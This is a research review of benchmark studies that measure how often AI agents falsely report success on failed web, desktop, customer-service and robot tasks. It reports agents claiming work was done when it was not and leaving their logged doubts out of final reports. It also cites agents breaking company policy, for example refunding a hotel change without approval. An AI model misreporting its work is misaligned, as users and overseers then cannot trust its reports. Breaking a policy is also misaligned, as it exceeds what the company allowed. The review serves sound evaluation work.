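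Neither model was reliably better. gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse than Mistral Small at counting and far better at deleting. The researcher concludes that reliability depends on the combination of model and task, but acknowledges that this conclusion is based mostly on one reversal in one row.

In separate runs of the login task on an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, the agent typed a username and password and clicked "Login". A "Logout" link appeared, which the agent correctly took as a sign that the login had succeeded. It then clicked the link and logged itself out, but still reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." With Mistral Small, the agent drew the same conclusion from the "Logout" link and stopped without clicking it.

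Llama finished a failed task as if it had succeeded in 34 of 89 runs, or 38%. The rate in individual sessions ranged from 10% to 60%, even though the code and prompt stayed the same and the researcher had set the model's randomness to zero. Three early sessions had rates of 60%, 60% and 50%, and the researcher nearly published a stable rate of about 55%. An agent's false-success rate from a single batch of runs may therefore be unreliable.

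Adding three decoy links at the top of the page, which moved "Logout" from first to fourth place, eliminated the failure in all 26 later runs. The agent no longer hit the destructive link, but it was no better at knowing when to stop.

Agents did report failure honestly in one condition, in which the researcher cleared the browser's cookies halfway through the login and forced the page to reload, ending the session. Mistral Small detected that the login page had returned and reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs, though it had reported none of its failures on the other tasks. A reappearing login page is easier to detect than a wrong count, which leaves the page looking normal, and the researcher suggests that agents report failures that are obvious enough. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to 20 runs with one model.

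The researcher discloses other weaknesses. One person wrote the harness, ran the tests and checked the results, and found five measurement errors along the way. In one, the harness leaked a description of the planned interference into the agent's prompt, which warned the agent. The researcher also withdrew an earlier claim that the login failure was common to browser agents in general, after two further tasks didn't support it. Nobody can repeat the Llama runs exactly, because the company hosting the model has removed it.

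### An agent that rarely gave a wrong answer

At least one browser agent rarely presented failed tasks as finished. Bhathal and Gupta (2025), in *WEBSIGHT*, tested a screenshot-based agent on 50 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites. The agent gave an answer in 35 tasks, and 34 of those answers were correct. In the other 15 tasks, it repeated actions in a loop until the ten-minute limit expired. Only 1 of its 16 failures therefore reached the user as a finished task.

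The agent has a separate component that examines the page after every action, which may have helped, but Bhathal and Gupta didn't test the agent without it. With 35 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 15%. The agent mostly looked things up, so it seldom had to check whether a website had saved what it submitted.

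## How often do agents claim success on failed desktop and file tasks?

In most of the desktop tests published in 2026, agents reported success on about nine in ten of the tasks they failed. This was true even of a system that completes 80% of its tasks. Only one agent, a small open model, had a much lower rate, probably because it ran out of steps before it could claim anything.

Several of these counts come from OSWorld, where a false success usually means the agent left a file or setting in the wrong state.

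### Claims on 361 OSWorld tasks

The fullest count of false success claims, from August 2026, is by Kumar and colleagues. Their system uses one model, qwen3.7-plus, in three roles. A "feasibility gate" first examines the machine to decide whether the task can be done. A planner then lists the states to reach, such as a saved spreadsheet with a pivot table on its second sheet. An executor does the work and calls `done` or `fail`. After `done`, the software enters a stage called "verifying", which checks nothing and passes the claim on as a success.

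UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the weaker open model, attempted the same tasks on the same machines, also with a limit of 100 steps.

| | qwen3.7-plus system | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 290 of 361 (80.3%) | 113 of 361 (31.3%) |
| Claims of success | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were right | 267 (80.7%) | 96 (44.9%) |
| Claims that were wrong | 64 | 118 |
| Successes never claimed | 23 | 17 |
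| Failures without a claim of success | 7 | 130 |

The paper's main text gives UI-TARS a success rate of 32.1%, which comes from a looser pass mark.

The stronger system's claims are right far more often than UI-TARS's, but almost entirely because it succeeds far more often. The gate correctly refused 20 impossible tasks. Of the other 341, the system completed 270 (79.2%), and its claims of success were right 80.7% of the time. Someone who already knew its success rate would have learned almost nothing from a claim. UI-TARS's claims were more informative, even though most were wrong, because a claim raised the chance that the task was complete from 31% to 45%.

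The wording of the claims wouldn't have helped much either. Of the 64 false claims, 61 mentioned no obstacle.

The executor never called `fail` in about 9,100 calls to the model, but its instructions on when to do so contradict each other. Under one passage, it should call `fail` as soon as a task seems impossible. Under a later one, it should reserve `fail` for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and not second-guess the gate. An executor that follows the second passage has no approved way to report that it tried and couldn't do the task. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the system's behaviour is largely a product of its prompts. They kept those prompts fixed throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's tendencies from that of its instructions.

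The paper also counts 142 "self-declared failures" by UI-TARS and concludes that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble. Its own figures make this doubtful. UI-TARS made no claim of success in 147 runs, and 147 runs reached the 100-step limit. If these are mostly the same runs, the agent usually ran out of steps rather than admitting failure. Only 130 of its failures lacked a claim of success, so at least 12 of the 142 "declared failures" were on tasks it had completed. Time-outs would explain this better than real admissions would. The fact that UI-TARS claimed success on only 48% of its failures is therefore weak evidence that it was more honest.

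The length of a run was a better indicator of success than the agent's claim. When the qwen3.7-plus system claimed success within ten steps, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 41% after more than fifty steps. Kumar and colleagues built an alarm that uses signals such as run length. Tasks spanning several applications made up about a quarter of the test but produced 27 of the 64 false claims.

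### Two more models on the same tasks

The first count alone would be weak evidence for a general pattern because it came from a single system with contradictory instructions. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a second count on the same 361 tasks, using a different harness and different models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It set a limit of 100 steps and counted the failed tasks that ended in a false "done".

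Each model ran with and without an added completion check. With the check, the agent lists visible signs that would show the task is complete. When the agent claims to be done, a separate call to the same model reviews the instruction, the screen and the recent actions, and can reject the claim. The numbers of failed tasks below are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Completion check | Failed tasks | Ended in a false "done" |
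|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 110 | 105 (95.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 99 | 91 (91.9%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 111 | 102 (91.9%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 116 | 100 (86.2%) |

These shares are close to the 90% for the qwen3.7-plus system, so the contradictory prompt probably isn't the whole explanation. If Sonnet also ended nearly all its successful runs with "done", about 30% of the claims it made without the check were wrong.

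The check helped Sonnet modestly but eliminated only two of Gemini's false completions. The share of failed tasks that Gemini claimed to have completed fell mainly because five more tasks failed, which does not benefit the user.

The check does catch some errors. In one run, the user asked for a slide number in red. The agent changed one of the presentation's two master slides and called `done`. The check rejected the claim because the number was still grey. The agent then changed the second master slide and called `done` again, but the check rejected this claim too because the agent hadn't saved the file.

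### When agents divide the work

Some systems split a task among several agents, so one agent has to rely on the others' completion claims. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ParaGUIBench, a benchmark of 233 tasks, such as colouring every loss-making month red in five workbooks.

In this system, GPT-5.4 plans the work and up to five copies of ByteDance's Doubao Seed-1.8 carry it out. Each worker has its own Ubuntu desktop and access to a shared folder. A worker receives one instruction, takes at most 25 steps, and returns a written summary with the locations of any files it produced. The planner receives the summaries but no screenshots, then assigns more work or gives a final answer. After the final answer, scripts check the outcome, for example by reading spreadsheet cells, saved bookmarks or the contents of a shopping cart.

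The system completed 108 tasks and failed 125. It reported success in 111 of the failures (89%). If it also reported success on all 108 completed tasks, about half of its success reports were wrong. Yu and colleagues call the other 14 failures honest, but these include runs that reached the overall limit of 200 steps, so the system may have admitted failure in fewer than 14.

The researchers went through the failed runs by hand and assigned each of the 111 false reports a main cause:

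- **Worker errors (59):** a worker misread a value, clicked in the wrong place, or reported that an item didn't exist when it did.
- **Bad division of the task (20):** in one case, the planner told a worker at each shop to bookmark that shop's cheapest item, and nobody compared prices across shops.
- **Bad combination of results (13):** the workers' results were correct, but the planner drew the wrong final answer from them.
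- **Premature claims (19):** a worker declared success on a task it hadn't solved.

So in most cases the agents didn't just stop early. They did the work, got it wrong and didn't notice.

Much like a user who reads only the final message, the planner never inspects the files itself. In one recorded run, four workers edited spreadsheets, and one of them accidentally moved some cells and then recovered. All four reported success, and the planner answered "Done", but the saved files failed the check. Further rounds give the planner more chances to correct a mistake, but it still doesn't inspect the files.

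Only 64 of ParaGUIBench's tasks involve searching, editing or filling in files, and most of the rest are web searches and shopping. The paper doesn't break down the 111 false reports by type of task. The system completed a smaller share of the file-editing tasks, 33%, and only one of the ten tasks that involved looking up information and entering it in a document or web form.

Yu and colleagues also ran single agents on the benchmark. Seed-1.8 failed 168 tasks after an average of 37 steps, mostly with confident wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 155 after an average of 80 steps, and the researchers describe it as well calibrated because it worked longer before failing. They don't report how many of those failures Sonnet claimed as successes, but Han and colleagues found that it did so in more than 90% of its failures on OSWorld. Working longer before failing therefore doesn't show that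 an agent reports its failures honestly.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Some tasks are impossible, for example because the program lacks the feature or the file doesn't exist. These tasks directly test whether an agent can report that it couldn't do what was asked.

In the system run by Kumar and colleagues, the gate correctly refused 20 of OSWorld's 27 impossible tasks before the executor started work, and it didn't refuse any possible ones. To decide, it used tools that read files, list open windows and search the web. It let the other seven impossible tasks through, and all seven ended in a false claim of success.

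In four of those seven, the executor correctly wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible. But its instructions presented the question as already settled, and it deferred to the gate and claimed success. On 14 of the 361 tasks, the gate used up its 20 turns without reaching a verdict, and the software treated the task as possible by default.

The gate's result of 20 out of 27 may also overstate how well it works, because its instructions closely follow OSWorld's idea of what is impossible. Under those instructions, needing a creative workaround is itself a sign that a task can't be done. But XLANG Lab found that agents had solved some tasks labelled impossible in ways its team hadn't considered, such as installing an extension to customise the background in the code editor VS Code. A user who wanted a different background would probably call that a success. A gate that rejects workarounds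 could refuse such requests, and a check based on the original label would count an agent's true claim of success as false.

Agents have done much worse without a separate gate. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) included 12 impossible tasks among its 181 tasks on Windows computers, involving dead web addresses, missing files or accounts the agent couldn't log in to. The agent could end any run with `DONE` or `FAIL`. Five models attempted the tasks with three kinds of input: a screenshot alone, a screenshot plus a text description of the interface, and a screenshot with numbered boxes around the buttons.

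| Model | Correct refusals out of 12, lowest to highest across inputs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 to 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 to 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages. Together they come to 10 correct refusals in 180 attempts.

An agent from the automation company UiPath, running on Gemini 3 Flash, did better on the impossible tasks, scoring 6 out of 12. But it completed only about one of the 169 possible tasks, and Li and colleagues attribute its high score to a tendency to judge tasks incomplete. An agent that always reported failure would score 12 out of 12, so refusals on impossible tasks are informative only alongside the number of possible tasks the agent wrongly refuses, which was zero for the gate.

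Li and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that agents often wrongly conclude that they have succeeded. That is plausible, but an agent could also fail an impossible task by using up its 20 steps without claiming success, and the published scores don't separate the two. An LLM judge decided the outcomes. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human reviewers on 100 tasks, but none of those tasks was impossible.

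### Newer models and longer tasks

These counts leave out many newer models. Kumar and colleagues list OSWorld leaderboard scores of 83.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 86.0% for Claude Fable 5, but these overall task scores don't show how often either model claimed success after failing a task, or how it handled the impossible tasks.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Kimi 2.6, MiniMax M3, Qwen 3.7-Plus and three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8) on its much longer tasks. It excludes tasks found to be infeasible, so it can't show how often agents claim success on impossible tasks. Its main results are completion rates and partial scores, which don't measure how often agents claimed success.

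It does include six tasks in which the agent should stop and ask the user something. In one, the agent must apply for a DS-2019, a document for exchange visitors to the United States, but the required financial evidence is missing. The weaker agents submitted the incomplete application instead of asking for the evidence. Agents also skipped checks when they had all the information they needed. In an expenses task, an agent looked up the account codes, compared the receipts with bank charges and submitted the claim, but the form could still have incorrect fields or missing documents.

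When an agent completes few tasks, most of its success claims may be wrong. Qwen 3.7-Plus completed only 2.8% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, using a simpler set-up than the three-part system. If it also claimed success on 90% of its failures on these tasks, about 97% of its success claims would be wrong. Under the same assumption, 78% would be wrong for Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest completion rate at 20.6%. The 97% and 78% figures are only illustrations, because agents may admit failure more often when a task takes hundreds of steps.

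## How reliable are claims about refunds, bookings and purchases?

In 45% to 47% of the runs they failed, agents on simulated airline and retail help desks told the customer that the work was done. These agents, like those in most of the large measurements of refunds and bookings, called a company's programming interface and never clicked through a website.

An agent that sends a command, for example to cancel a reservation, receives a structured reply, often with an explicit error message if the command failed. A browser agent usually has to judge from the page alone whether its action succeeded.

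Customer-service agents and computer-use agents both write their closing messages from what they have seen, and nothing forces those messages to match the database. The rates measured for customer-service agents may not apply to agents that use a browser or desktop. A browser agent has more ways to fail without noticing. Customer-service agents can also give up in an accepted way, by transferring the customer to a person, whereas the instructions for the desktop system that Kumar and colleagues ran discouraged it from reporting failure. Advani, who made the airline and retail measurements, leaves open whether the findings extend to web navigation.

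### Refunds and flight changes on tau2-bench

In a study published in June 2026, Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight models from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. A language model plays the customer, and a run passes if the final database matches the one specified for the task. In one false success Advani cites, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to their card, but the database has no record of it.

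| Domain | Runs | Failed | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs, based on word patterns that Advani applied to the closing messages. "Honest failure" is a broad category here. It includes messages in which the agent hands the customer to a person and messages that end with a question such as "shall I proceed?". An agent that asks this has neither claimed success nor admitted failure.

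To test the patterns, Advani labelled 200 of the messages by hand, half marked as false successes and half as honest failures. The hand labels agreed with the patterns on 92% of the false successes and 91% of the honest failures. GPT-5, given the same runs and definitions, agreed with the hand labels on 83.5%.

The hand check didn't cover the unclear messages. If all of them were false successes, the airline share would rise from the published 45% to 62%, and the retail share from 47% to 71%. The published figures are therefore closer to the bottom of the plausible range than to the middle.

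A customer told "your refund has been processed" needs to know how often such claims are wrong. The agents completed about 78% of the airline and retail tasks. If every successful run ended with a completion claim, about 11% of the airline claims and 12% of the retail claims were wrong. The shares would be higher if some successful runs ended without a claim.

GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in roughly 30% to 35%, the Gemini 3 models and GLM-5 in 40% to 50%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The Qwen model is trained to reason at length before it answers, so such training does not guarantee accurate reports. These rates pool the three domains, so a model that failed mostly in telecom would look honest for that reason alone. Developers have since released successors to most of these models, so the ranking is of little use for deciding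 which current agent to trust.

### The telecom exception

In telecom, only 15 of 442 failed runs (3%) were labelled as false successes. Labelling problems can't explain the whole difference between telecom and airlines, because even if every unclear telecom message were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the lowest estimate for airlines. The 3% figure is still uncertain, though. About 349 telecom runs were labelled "honest failures", and if the patterns mislabelled 9% of those, as they did in the hand-checked sample, up to 31 more runs could be false successes.

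In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also see and change the shared state. A customer who sees that the phone still has no signal can object before the agent finishes, and the agent then has to keep working or admit that it is stuck. Advani suggests that this kind of independent check suppresses false success.

The hypothesis is sensible, but one domain isn't enough to establish it. Telecom tasks involve troubleshooting devices rather than moving money or changing flights, so they also differ in the commands available, the rules the agent must follow and when it should hand over to a person. Any of these differences could lower the rate. A proper test would run the same tasks both with a customer who can see the state and with one who can't. Advani asks for more domains with shared control before anyone draws a causal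 conclusion.

### Older agents on everyday apps

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, using the agent's own status field instead of word patterns. Among the failed runs with an explicit status, the agent marked 1,425 (75.8%) as `success` and 454 as `fail`.

This result is now mainly of historical interest because the models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, are all several generations old. The figure also covers only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote `fail`.

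The AppWorld results make it less likely that the false successes in tau2-bench were a by-product of searching messages for words such as "successfully". AppWorld uses a status field instead of a word search, and the pattern still appears. The two designs also gave similar results, 74.9% and 77.3%.

Among the apps that Advani singles out, the imitation Amazon had the lowest rate of false success claims. Agents claimed success in 65.2% of failed shopping tasks with a status, compared with 94.5% on Spotify and 91.9% on the note-taking app SimpleNote. Advani suggests that failure is harder to miss in shopping tasks because an order requires a concrete change, while many music and note tasks consist mostly of reading. The data fit this explanation, though nobody varied the kind of task while holding the rest constant.

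Agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of failures at the lowest of three difficulty levels and 70.1% at the highest. On the easiest tasks, agents made an average of 23 calls to the apps before falsely claiming success and 37 before admitting failure, so those that made false claims seem to have stopped early. On the hardest tasks, false claims came after more calls than admissions did (51 versus 34).

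### ThinkingBox

Microsoft has tested much newer models in ThinkingBox, an environment where agents handle requests for five fictional organisations: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and tells the guest that it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty, as a real guest would discover at check-in.

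The guest is simulated, like all the customers in ThinkingBox. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the full benchmark of 507 tasks. Every run of a task starts from the same records and passes only if the final records match the expected ones.

Each model attempted each of the 507 tasks 20 times, for 10,140 runs per model. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its runs, the highest rate in the paper. It passed 401 tasks at least once but only 241 all 20 times. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 passed 476 tasks at least once and just 68 every time. A customer whose last booking change went through therefore has limited reason to trust the agent's claim about the next one, even if the request is identical.

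ThinkingBox stores the whole conversation, but what the agent told the customer rarely affects its scores. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the verdict depends only on the records, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly can pass, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. On the other 30, an LLM judge also checks specific properties of the final message, such as whether it warns the guest that a quiet room is subject to availability.

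No false-success rate is available for ThinkingBox. The closest substitute is an analysis of how many failed runs would have looked finished to someone who saw only the conversation or the list of commands. It covers 121,680 runs by 12 models, and 79,853 of those runs failed.

| What was visible in the failed run | Runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent signalled that it was done and asked no question | 67,763 | 85% |
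| It had also used a command that changes records | 64,586 | 81% |
| The last reply from the system also contained no explicit error | 53,697 | 67% |

The signal in the first row is a completion action, which an agent also uses after telling a customer that it can't help. So the 85% isn't comparable with Advani's 36%, which counts only failed runs whose closing message claimed that an action was completed. The second and third rows exclude some of the refusals, but they still don't require the agent to claim that it completed anything.

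The completion action was nonetheless a poor indicator of success. Even if all 41,827 successful runs ended cleanly, 62% of the runs that ended cleanly had failed. Weak models account for much of this. The 12 models together passed only about 34% of their runs, half the rate of Claude Opus 5, so the share of failures among clean endings would be much lower for the best models.

Some of the failures are unambiguous false reports. In one recorded run, an employee of the fictional bank had read-only access to an admin panel and asked for write access. The agent tried to grant it and received an error stating that the employee already had access to the application. The agent then ended the conversation after telling the employee that it had updated the access. The access hadn't changed, and the agent had never created the support ticket that the bank's policy requires.

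Errors of this general type were common. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their most visible problem, and on average 79.9% of a model's failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. They put a run in this category even if it also fit others, so the figure measures how often such problems occurred in failed runs, not how often they caused the failure.

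The simulated customers may have caused a small share of the failures. Two LLM judges examined 19,390 of their replies and marked 6.3% as containing a contradiction or an important unsupported claim. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the marked replies they sampled, so the true rate is probably lower.

ThinkingBox can't settle the question about telecom either. Its simulated customers can't see the records, and they are instructed to reply "Thanks, that solves it" if the agent's message appears to resolve the request. Like the airline and retail customers in tau2-bench, they can judge only by the agent's account.

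### Failed runs in which the customer was told the truth

An agent can fail a ThinkingBox run without misleading the customer. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a traveller who wants to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller that it was done. The room had been changed as the traveller was told, but these runs failed because the agent broke the policy.

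In a similar run at the car insurer, the customer asked for more time to make a $210 payment, and the agent granted the extension and correctly reported the new due date. But the customer had already received the maximum of two extensions within 12 months, so the check required the agent to refuse.

In a third run, a customer asked for an update on a support ticket. The agent looked it up and correctly reported that it was open. The run also failed, because the retailer's policy on missing parcels requires the agent to put the ticket on hold, a step the customer had no reason to know or care about.

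All three count as failures in the table above, alongside the quiet room that nobody recorded. The three are serious for the company, and an extension granted in error could become a problem for the customer if the insurer later withdraws it, but none of them is a booking that never existed. The published breakdown only partly separates these two kinds of failure. Of the failed runs, 25% were missing a required change, 43% contained an extra change, and 78% had a wrong value somewhere. These groups overlap, and a wrong value could be a customer's travel date or an internal ticket status.

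The ThinkingBox failure rate is a poor estimate of how often a user's own browser agent would misreport a booking. In the policy tasks, a company's agent can satisfy the customer and still fail because it broke the company's rules. If a browser agent booked the same room, the website would normally enforce the hotel's rules, and the user would judge the agent by whether the right booking exists.

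Microsoft also used the check to train Qwen3.8-27B on tasks outside the benchmark, rewarding it whenever the final records were right. After training, it passed 107 tasks on all 20 attempts, up from 38, and left the $1,450 booking alone every time. With fewer failures, the agent should make fewer wrong claims. For most tasks, though, a failed run gets no reward whether the agent admits the failure or hides it, so this training doesn't directly encourage the agent to report its remaining failures honestly.

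### Visa's shopping test

ThinkingBox's retail tasks mostly concern existing orders. The largest recent test of choosing and buying something new is the Agentic Commerce Benchmark, which Visa (2026) released on 5 November. Visa has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells payment services for shopping agents. The benchmark tested 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping challenges, and the models passed 57.2% of the runs overall. The best models passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%.

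*AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test in which a second AI agent played the shopper. The shopper had a list of requirements, such as a television with Dolby Vision and a 30-day return window, but volunteered only some of them. The model being tested had to draw out the rest and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable. It also had to uncover enough information to justify its decision, so that a lucky guess would not count.

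The model still decided to buy in about 53% of the failed runs, according to 蘇 (2026), *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, a report on Visa's announcement in Taiwan a week later. That announcement gave a slightly lower pass rate of 56.6%, so about 23% of all runs ended in a purchase that Visa counted as a failure. Some of those products may still have suited the shopper, because a model that bought the right television without asking enough questions also failed.

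Results varied from one attempt to the next, as they did in ThinkingBox. Each model tried each challenge three times and passed all three attempts in only 33% of cases.

These scores measure whether the model made a justified decision. They don't cover what it told the shopper afterwards, so they can't be turned into a false-success rate. If a model bought the wrong television, one without Dolby Vision, and reported "I've bought you a television", its report would be true even though the purchase was bad. A record of the order would only confirm that the purchase had gone through.

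The first round of Visa's test also leaves out checkout, payment and order creation, the steps at which an order can silently fail. It covers the choice of product, and the other steps are planned additions. Once they are added, researchers could compare an agent's claim that it placed an order with a record of whether it did.

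## Why do agents report success after a failure?

In many of the failures that researchers have traced, the agent did much of the task but left out part of it or got part wrong, and didn't check the result properly. Some harnesses also contribute by giving the agent no good way to report failure. It is much harder to tell whether an agent believed its own report. The recorded runs contain no clear sign of deliberate deception, but the experiments weren't designed to find it.

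### A missed final step

Many applications apply a change only when the user presses a final button, and an agent can stop just before pressing it. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) records one such run. For the study, eight blind people used a computer-use agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications. The agent ran on GPT-5, and the researchers later repeated the commands with four other models.

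One command was to save a Word document as a PDF. The agent opened the export option and selected PDF but didn't click the final Save button, so the file wasn't exported. The researchers don't say how this run ended, but in their software the agent signals completion with a `done` output, and the user then hears that the task is complete. A sighted user might notice that the export window is still open, while a blind user would have to look for the file with a screen reader.

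An almost finished task is easy to mistake for a finished one. GPT-5 partly completed 431 of the commands, carrying out an average of 68% of the required steps before going wrong.

Agents also make the opposite mistake. In Excel, an agent added the sheet the user had asked for but didn't recognise that it was finished, so it kept adding more. In Word, an agent wrongly reported that there was no option for custom margins. Kodandaram and colleagues found problems with stopping in 76 of GPT-5's 431 partly completed commands (18%). These problems include both stopping too early and carrying on too long, so the figure isn't a false-success rate.

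### Parts left out and contents left unchecked

An agent has more to keep track of when a request has several parts. In the same study, when a user asked for text in Arial at size 14, the agent sometimes changed the font but not the size. GPT-5 lost track of a requirement like this in 89 of the 431 partly completed commands (21%).

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *DevicesWorld*, found similar omissions in tasks spread across Android phones, Linux computers and a simulated smart home. The best of the five systems they tested completed 12.5% of the tasks. In 58% of the failed runs, the agent declared the task complete, and in the rest it ran out of steps or time. GPT-5.5 declared the task complete in 75% of its failed runs. If it also did so in all its successful runs, about 85% of its declarations were wrong.

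The researchers gave each false declaration one main cause, based on the earliest serious mistake in the run:

- In 45%, the agent produced the required file, record or setting, but with the wrong contents.
- In 26%, it worked on all the devices but left something wrong on at least two of them.
- In the remaining 29%, it left out part of the task, put the result in the wrong place, or didn't confirm that something had been saved or sent.

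In a typical omission, the agent finishes the main spreadsheet but leaves out the text message the user also wanted. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't prevent this. In UFO³, a planner assigns subtasks to an agent on each device, yet omissions made up 20% of its false declarations, the largest share of any system tested. If the planner leaves a required result off its list, none of the other agents will produce it.

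The 45% with wrong contents includes runs in which the agent checked its work, but too superficially. Agents often confirmed that a file existed or that a command had run without an error but didn't look inside the file, so they could miss problems such as missing columns in a spreadsheet.

A more careful check doesn't help if the agent has misunderstood what the user wants. In one document-editing run by Kumar and colleagues, the agent's plan rested on wrong assumptions about the document's style. The agent followed the plan correctly, so comparing the document with the plan would not have revealed the mistake. That document would have scored 0.29 out of 1, compared with 0.99 when the researchers gave the same agent the right content.

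### Treating an action as proof of its result

In *DevicesWorld*, Li and colleagues describe agents that mistake clicking a button, or seeing a screen that looks right, for getting the result. For example, an agent clicks Send and declares the task complete, but the message isn't in the conversation. This failure to confirm the result was the main cause of 20% of GPT-5.5's false declarations, the highest share among the five systems.

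An agent can also reason from weak evidence to a confident report of success, as one agent did when it took a "Login" link as proof that it had logged in. Long reasoning does not necessarily prevent this, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview's high rate of false success in Advani's data showed.

Some agents do test the result before claiming success. In one successful run of the system that Kumar and colleagues studied, the agent was asked to brighten a picture from a presentation and save it to the desktop, and it ran code to measure how much brighter the picture had become. The harness didn't require this check, so a user can't count on the agent to repeat it.

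### Doubts that the final report leaves out

An agent's working notes, the reasoning it writes between actions, sometimes contain doubts that it doesn't report to the user. Kumar and colleagues quote the notes from six failed runs. In a browser task, the agent wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." In an image-editing task, it suspected that it was switching the same checkboxes on and off. It ended both runs by calling `done`, and both scored zero. Five of the six runs ended with a `done` call, and the other ran out of steps.

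Six quotations could be unusual cases, so the researchers also searched the notes from all 361 runs for 16 kinds of phrase, such as "not working", "try again" and "start over". They finalized the list before running any monitoring experiments.

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one such phrase | 59 of 71 (83%) | 131 of 290 (45%) |
| Average number of matches per run | 25.6 | 3.5 |
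| Median number of matches per run | 5 | 0 |
| Matches per ten calls to the model | 3.5 | 1.1 |

Failed runs were 2.4 times as long on average, but this explains only part of the difference, because the phrases were also about three times as frequent per call.

The notes are still a poor guide to whether a particular run failed. The list includes phrases such as "instead of" and "more efficient", which don't necessarily express doubt, and agents often solve a problem by trying another approach. Of the 190 runs with at least one match, 131 succeeded, so warning the user whenever a run had a match would mostly raise false alarms. The user needs to know whether a problem remained at the end, and the system's false claims almost never mentioned one.

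In 12 of the 71 failures, the notes contained none of the phrases. In those runs, the agent may not have noticed anything wrong.

### Harnesses that make failure hard to report

Sometimes the success report comes mostly from the harness. Two of the AppWorld agent designs never wrote any status except `success`, so readers can't tell from their reports what the model had concluded.

The agent that Kumar and colleagues studied had contradictory instructions about when to call `fail`, and it never called it. In one quoted run, the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then called `done`.

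A harness can also turn an agent's honest report of failure into a false report of success. Li and colleagues describe cases in UFO³ where an agent on one device reported that it hadn't created the required result, but ended its subtask with the command `FINISH`. The software then treated the subtask as complete.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a clearer design because its agents can stop without claiming success. They control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks or hanging up a mug. They see the scene through cameras and write code to move the arms. Their instructions are to call `done` when the task is complete or when they can't proceed, and the command has a separate true-or-false field for whether they succeeded.

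Across nine systems, only 74 of 491 failed robot attempts (15%) ended with a claim of success, compared with about nine in ten in most of the desktop tests. The clearer command can't explain the whole difference, because many of the robot attempts hit a limit before the agent could claim anything, and the tasks were very different. To isolate the effect of the command, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same tasks with both designs.

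### Some agents admit more of their failures

Agents differ in how often they report failure, even when they have a clear way to do so. Lyu and colleagues published a full breakdown for their three strongest systems, each of which made 75 attempts. Two of these systems use the same model, Claude Opus 5, in different harnesses.

| System | Failed attempts | Admitted failure | Claimed success | Made no claim |
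|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 20 | 14 (70%) | 3 (15%) | 3 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | 38 | 14 (37%) | 13 (34%) | 11 (29%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 12 (29%) | 11 (27%) | 18 (44%) |

The difference between the two Opus systems comes from the attempts in the last column, which ended without a claim. All of them reached a limit on simulated time or on calls to the robot's controls before the agent could report whether it had succeeded. Among the remaining failures, Opus admitted 14 of 27 in one harness and 12 of 23 in the other, or 52% in both. GPT-6 Astra admitted 14 of 17 (82%).

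Only 3 of GPT-6 Astra's 57 claims of success were wrong (5%), compared with 27% for Opus in either harness. This is partly because it failed less often, but it also reported a larger share of its failures. That combination is encouraging, because the most capable desktop system in the comparison by Kumar and colleagues reported none of its failures.

The evidence for a difference between the models is still limited. It depends on 17 failures by GPT-6 Astra, which ran only in Codex CLI, so the harness may have contributed to the difference. A dropped block may also be easier to notice than a form that a website failed to save.

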